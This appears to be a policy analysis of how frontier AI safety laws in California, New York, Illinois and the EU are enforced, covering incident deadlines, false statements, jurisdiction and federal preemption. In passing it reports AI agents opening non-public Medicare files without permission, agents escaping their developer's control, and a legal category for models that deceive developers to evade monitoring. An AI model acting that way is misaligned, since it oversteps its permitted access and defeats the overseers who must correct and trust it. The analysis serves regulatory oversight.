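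California's experience shows why penalties for incomplete answers matter. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a company resists an American subpoena, the state has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time. The Commission can fine a company separately for an incomplete answer.

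As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not issued a fine over a general-purpose model by early December, though four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Commission has imposed large fines under other digital laws, including €890 million on Google in July 2026 for breaching the Digital Markets Act.

### When the clock starts

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois normally allow 72 hours. EU law requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that signed it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity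 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

All of these periods depend on what the developer knows, not on when the event happened, which can be weeks earlier. In Australia, for example, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

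The state laws would not have required that notice, because they make developers report to a state agency, not to the organisation whose files an agent opened. If the deadlines above had applied to it, OpenAI would have met California's only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline and the EU Code's five-day deadline even if it had discovered the access on 31 August.

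The Medicare case probably did not trigger a duty to report in California at all. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody touched the weights here.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. That takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No harm on that scale is known here.
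- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may have lost control, but nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is therefore the only possible ground for a report. The state would need evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, and opening files without permission is not deception by itself. The state would also have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so the same would probably apply there, though neither reporting duty had taken effect in 2026.

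This gap is serious because an agent entering a government's health records is a warning a regulator would want, even if it causes no injury. In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues cite unauthorised access to outside databases as a risk that was once hypothetical and is now documented. They recommend that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how that information is sorted as a central design choice.

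Sorting reports matters because a wider definition would bring in many more of them. OpenAI's losses of control alone would have produced more than 80. One solution is to require a short notice within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, and a full report only if the agency asks for one or the harm is severe.

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for problems. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity in December instead of August, a 15-day period would have started four months later. A law could instead start the period when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the problem. That standard would be easier to dispute in court, but a developer could no longer gain time by leaving its logs unread.

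### Proving that a statement was false

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state must therefore show what the developer said, what was true at the time, and what its staff knew or should have known.

The complaint against OpenAI illustrates the difficulty, although it relies on a different law. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A missed alert is good evidence that monitoring was poor, but weaker evidence that the people who wrote the assurance knew it was poor. "Strict control" also has no agreed meaning, so OpenAI can argue that its controls were strict by the standards of the time.

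A precise statement is much easier to disprove than a vague one. If a developer says that a classifier screened every biology request in June, a single unscreened request in the log disproves the claim. Regulators can get precise statements by asking precise questions, so the Commission's information requests have an advantage over waiting for a company to say something misleading in public. The Commission can fine a provider for a false answer whether it was intentional or negligent.

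Insiders can tell regulators what documents leave out. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

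Regulators then need people to read these records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days and about $400,000 in computing credits. If each of 80 incidents needed as much work, a regulator would need $32 million in computing and 1,440 working days, or about six and a half years for one person. Most of the incidents were probably much smaller, but a state office with a handful of specialists still could not thoroughly investigate even one large developer.

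Authorities have begun to hire for this work. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Few people are qualified, and developers want them too. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Foreign developers and unreleased models

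A state can easily enforce its law against a company that has offices, customers and bank accounts in the state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's courts have jurisdiction over it. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights online may have no offices, customers or bank accounts in the United States. A state attorney general could still sue if residents used the model, but would struggle to collect a penalty, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already downloaded.

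The EU partly addresses the difficulty of enforcing its rules against foreign providers by requiring most of them to appoint a representative in the EU, who must answer the AI Office's inquiries. The Commission can also threaten to bar a provider from the EU's large market, but this threat matters much less to a company that gives its models away than to one that sells access to them.

The states have the clearer rules for models used only inside a company. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, incident reports for any frontier model, and regular summaries of internal risks from large developers to the Office of Emergency Services. Only the transparency report requirement depends on the developer making the model available to others. Covering internal models matters because one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

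The EU AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines treat development before release as part of a model's lifecycle, but it is less clear what the Act requires for an experimental model that never reaches customers. According to etailment, when journalists asked about the models involved in the summer's incidents, the Commission declined to discuss specific versions or say whether they were available in the EU.

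### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which only stops them from demanding less. If a federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline under either approach. A state that wanted reports within 24 hours could require them under a floor but not under a ceiling.

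Supporters of a ceiling argue that developers offer the same models nationwide, that complying with different state rules is expensive, and that Congress should handle risks that cross state lines. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

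The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of them in 2025 alone. The three frontier laws cover few companies, use the same thresholds and require similar documents, so replacing them would save much less. At a panel in December, even the example of conflicting rules that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave was about online age verification (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

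Critics of a ceiling answer that Congress has no comparable law and that a ceiling could leave states unable to respond to new dangers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, at the December panel. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 125 times larger after three years. Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep control of subjects such as fraud and children's safety.

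Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, which therefore override them.

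The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law this way. EPIC is surely right about the president's order alone, since an executive order is not a statute. The FTC's position is less simple, because valid federal regulations can override state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency.

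Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even without legal power to preempt them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law with the same thresholds as California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

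The FRONTIER Act is the main bill to watch. Its July version would have set a maximum for developers' duties without affecting general law or rules for deployers. Representative Trahan's rewrite would set a minimum instead. Lau and colleagues add that the rewrite would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

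A federal floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required reports within 48 hours but no outside audit. Illinois, which requires an audit but allows 72 hours for reports, would be stricter on audits and looser on reporting. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, Illinois would keep its audit duty and lose its 72-hour deadline. If they compared them as a whole, Illinois might keep or lose its entire law. The final text would need to specify which method applies, preferably the first.

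The largest developers now ask for more regulation, at least in general terms. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help coordinating a slowdown treaty with China. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Its proposals in September 2026 began with embedded evaluators, which it adopted without waiting for legislation.

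These proposals are useful evidence that stricter rules are workable, since the companies would have to follow them. But critics have reason to judge the companies by how they behave under existing rules. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation during the same months it was asking for a stronger law. Gyges also noted that Anthropic can revoke its evaluators' authority.

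### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord took effect at once and includes Nvidia, which the state laws might not cover. But a company that breaks it faces no fine, and no agency can sue over the breach itself.

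The accord could still matter indirectly in court. California's suit treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as potentially deceptive business practices. A company that announced it had robust internal controls, knowing it did not, could face a similar claim. But the state would first have to establish what "robust" means, as with "strict control".

Congress had still not enacted a frontier AI statute by early December. In November, a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to write and promote legislation. That month's elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, which makes a federal limit on state laws less likely, although President Trump could veto any bill they pass. The new Congress meets in January 2027, when New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect.
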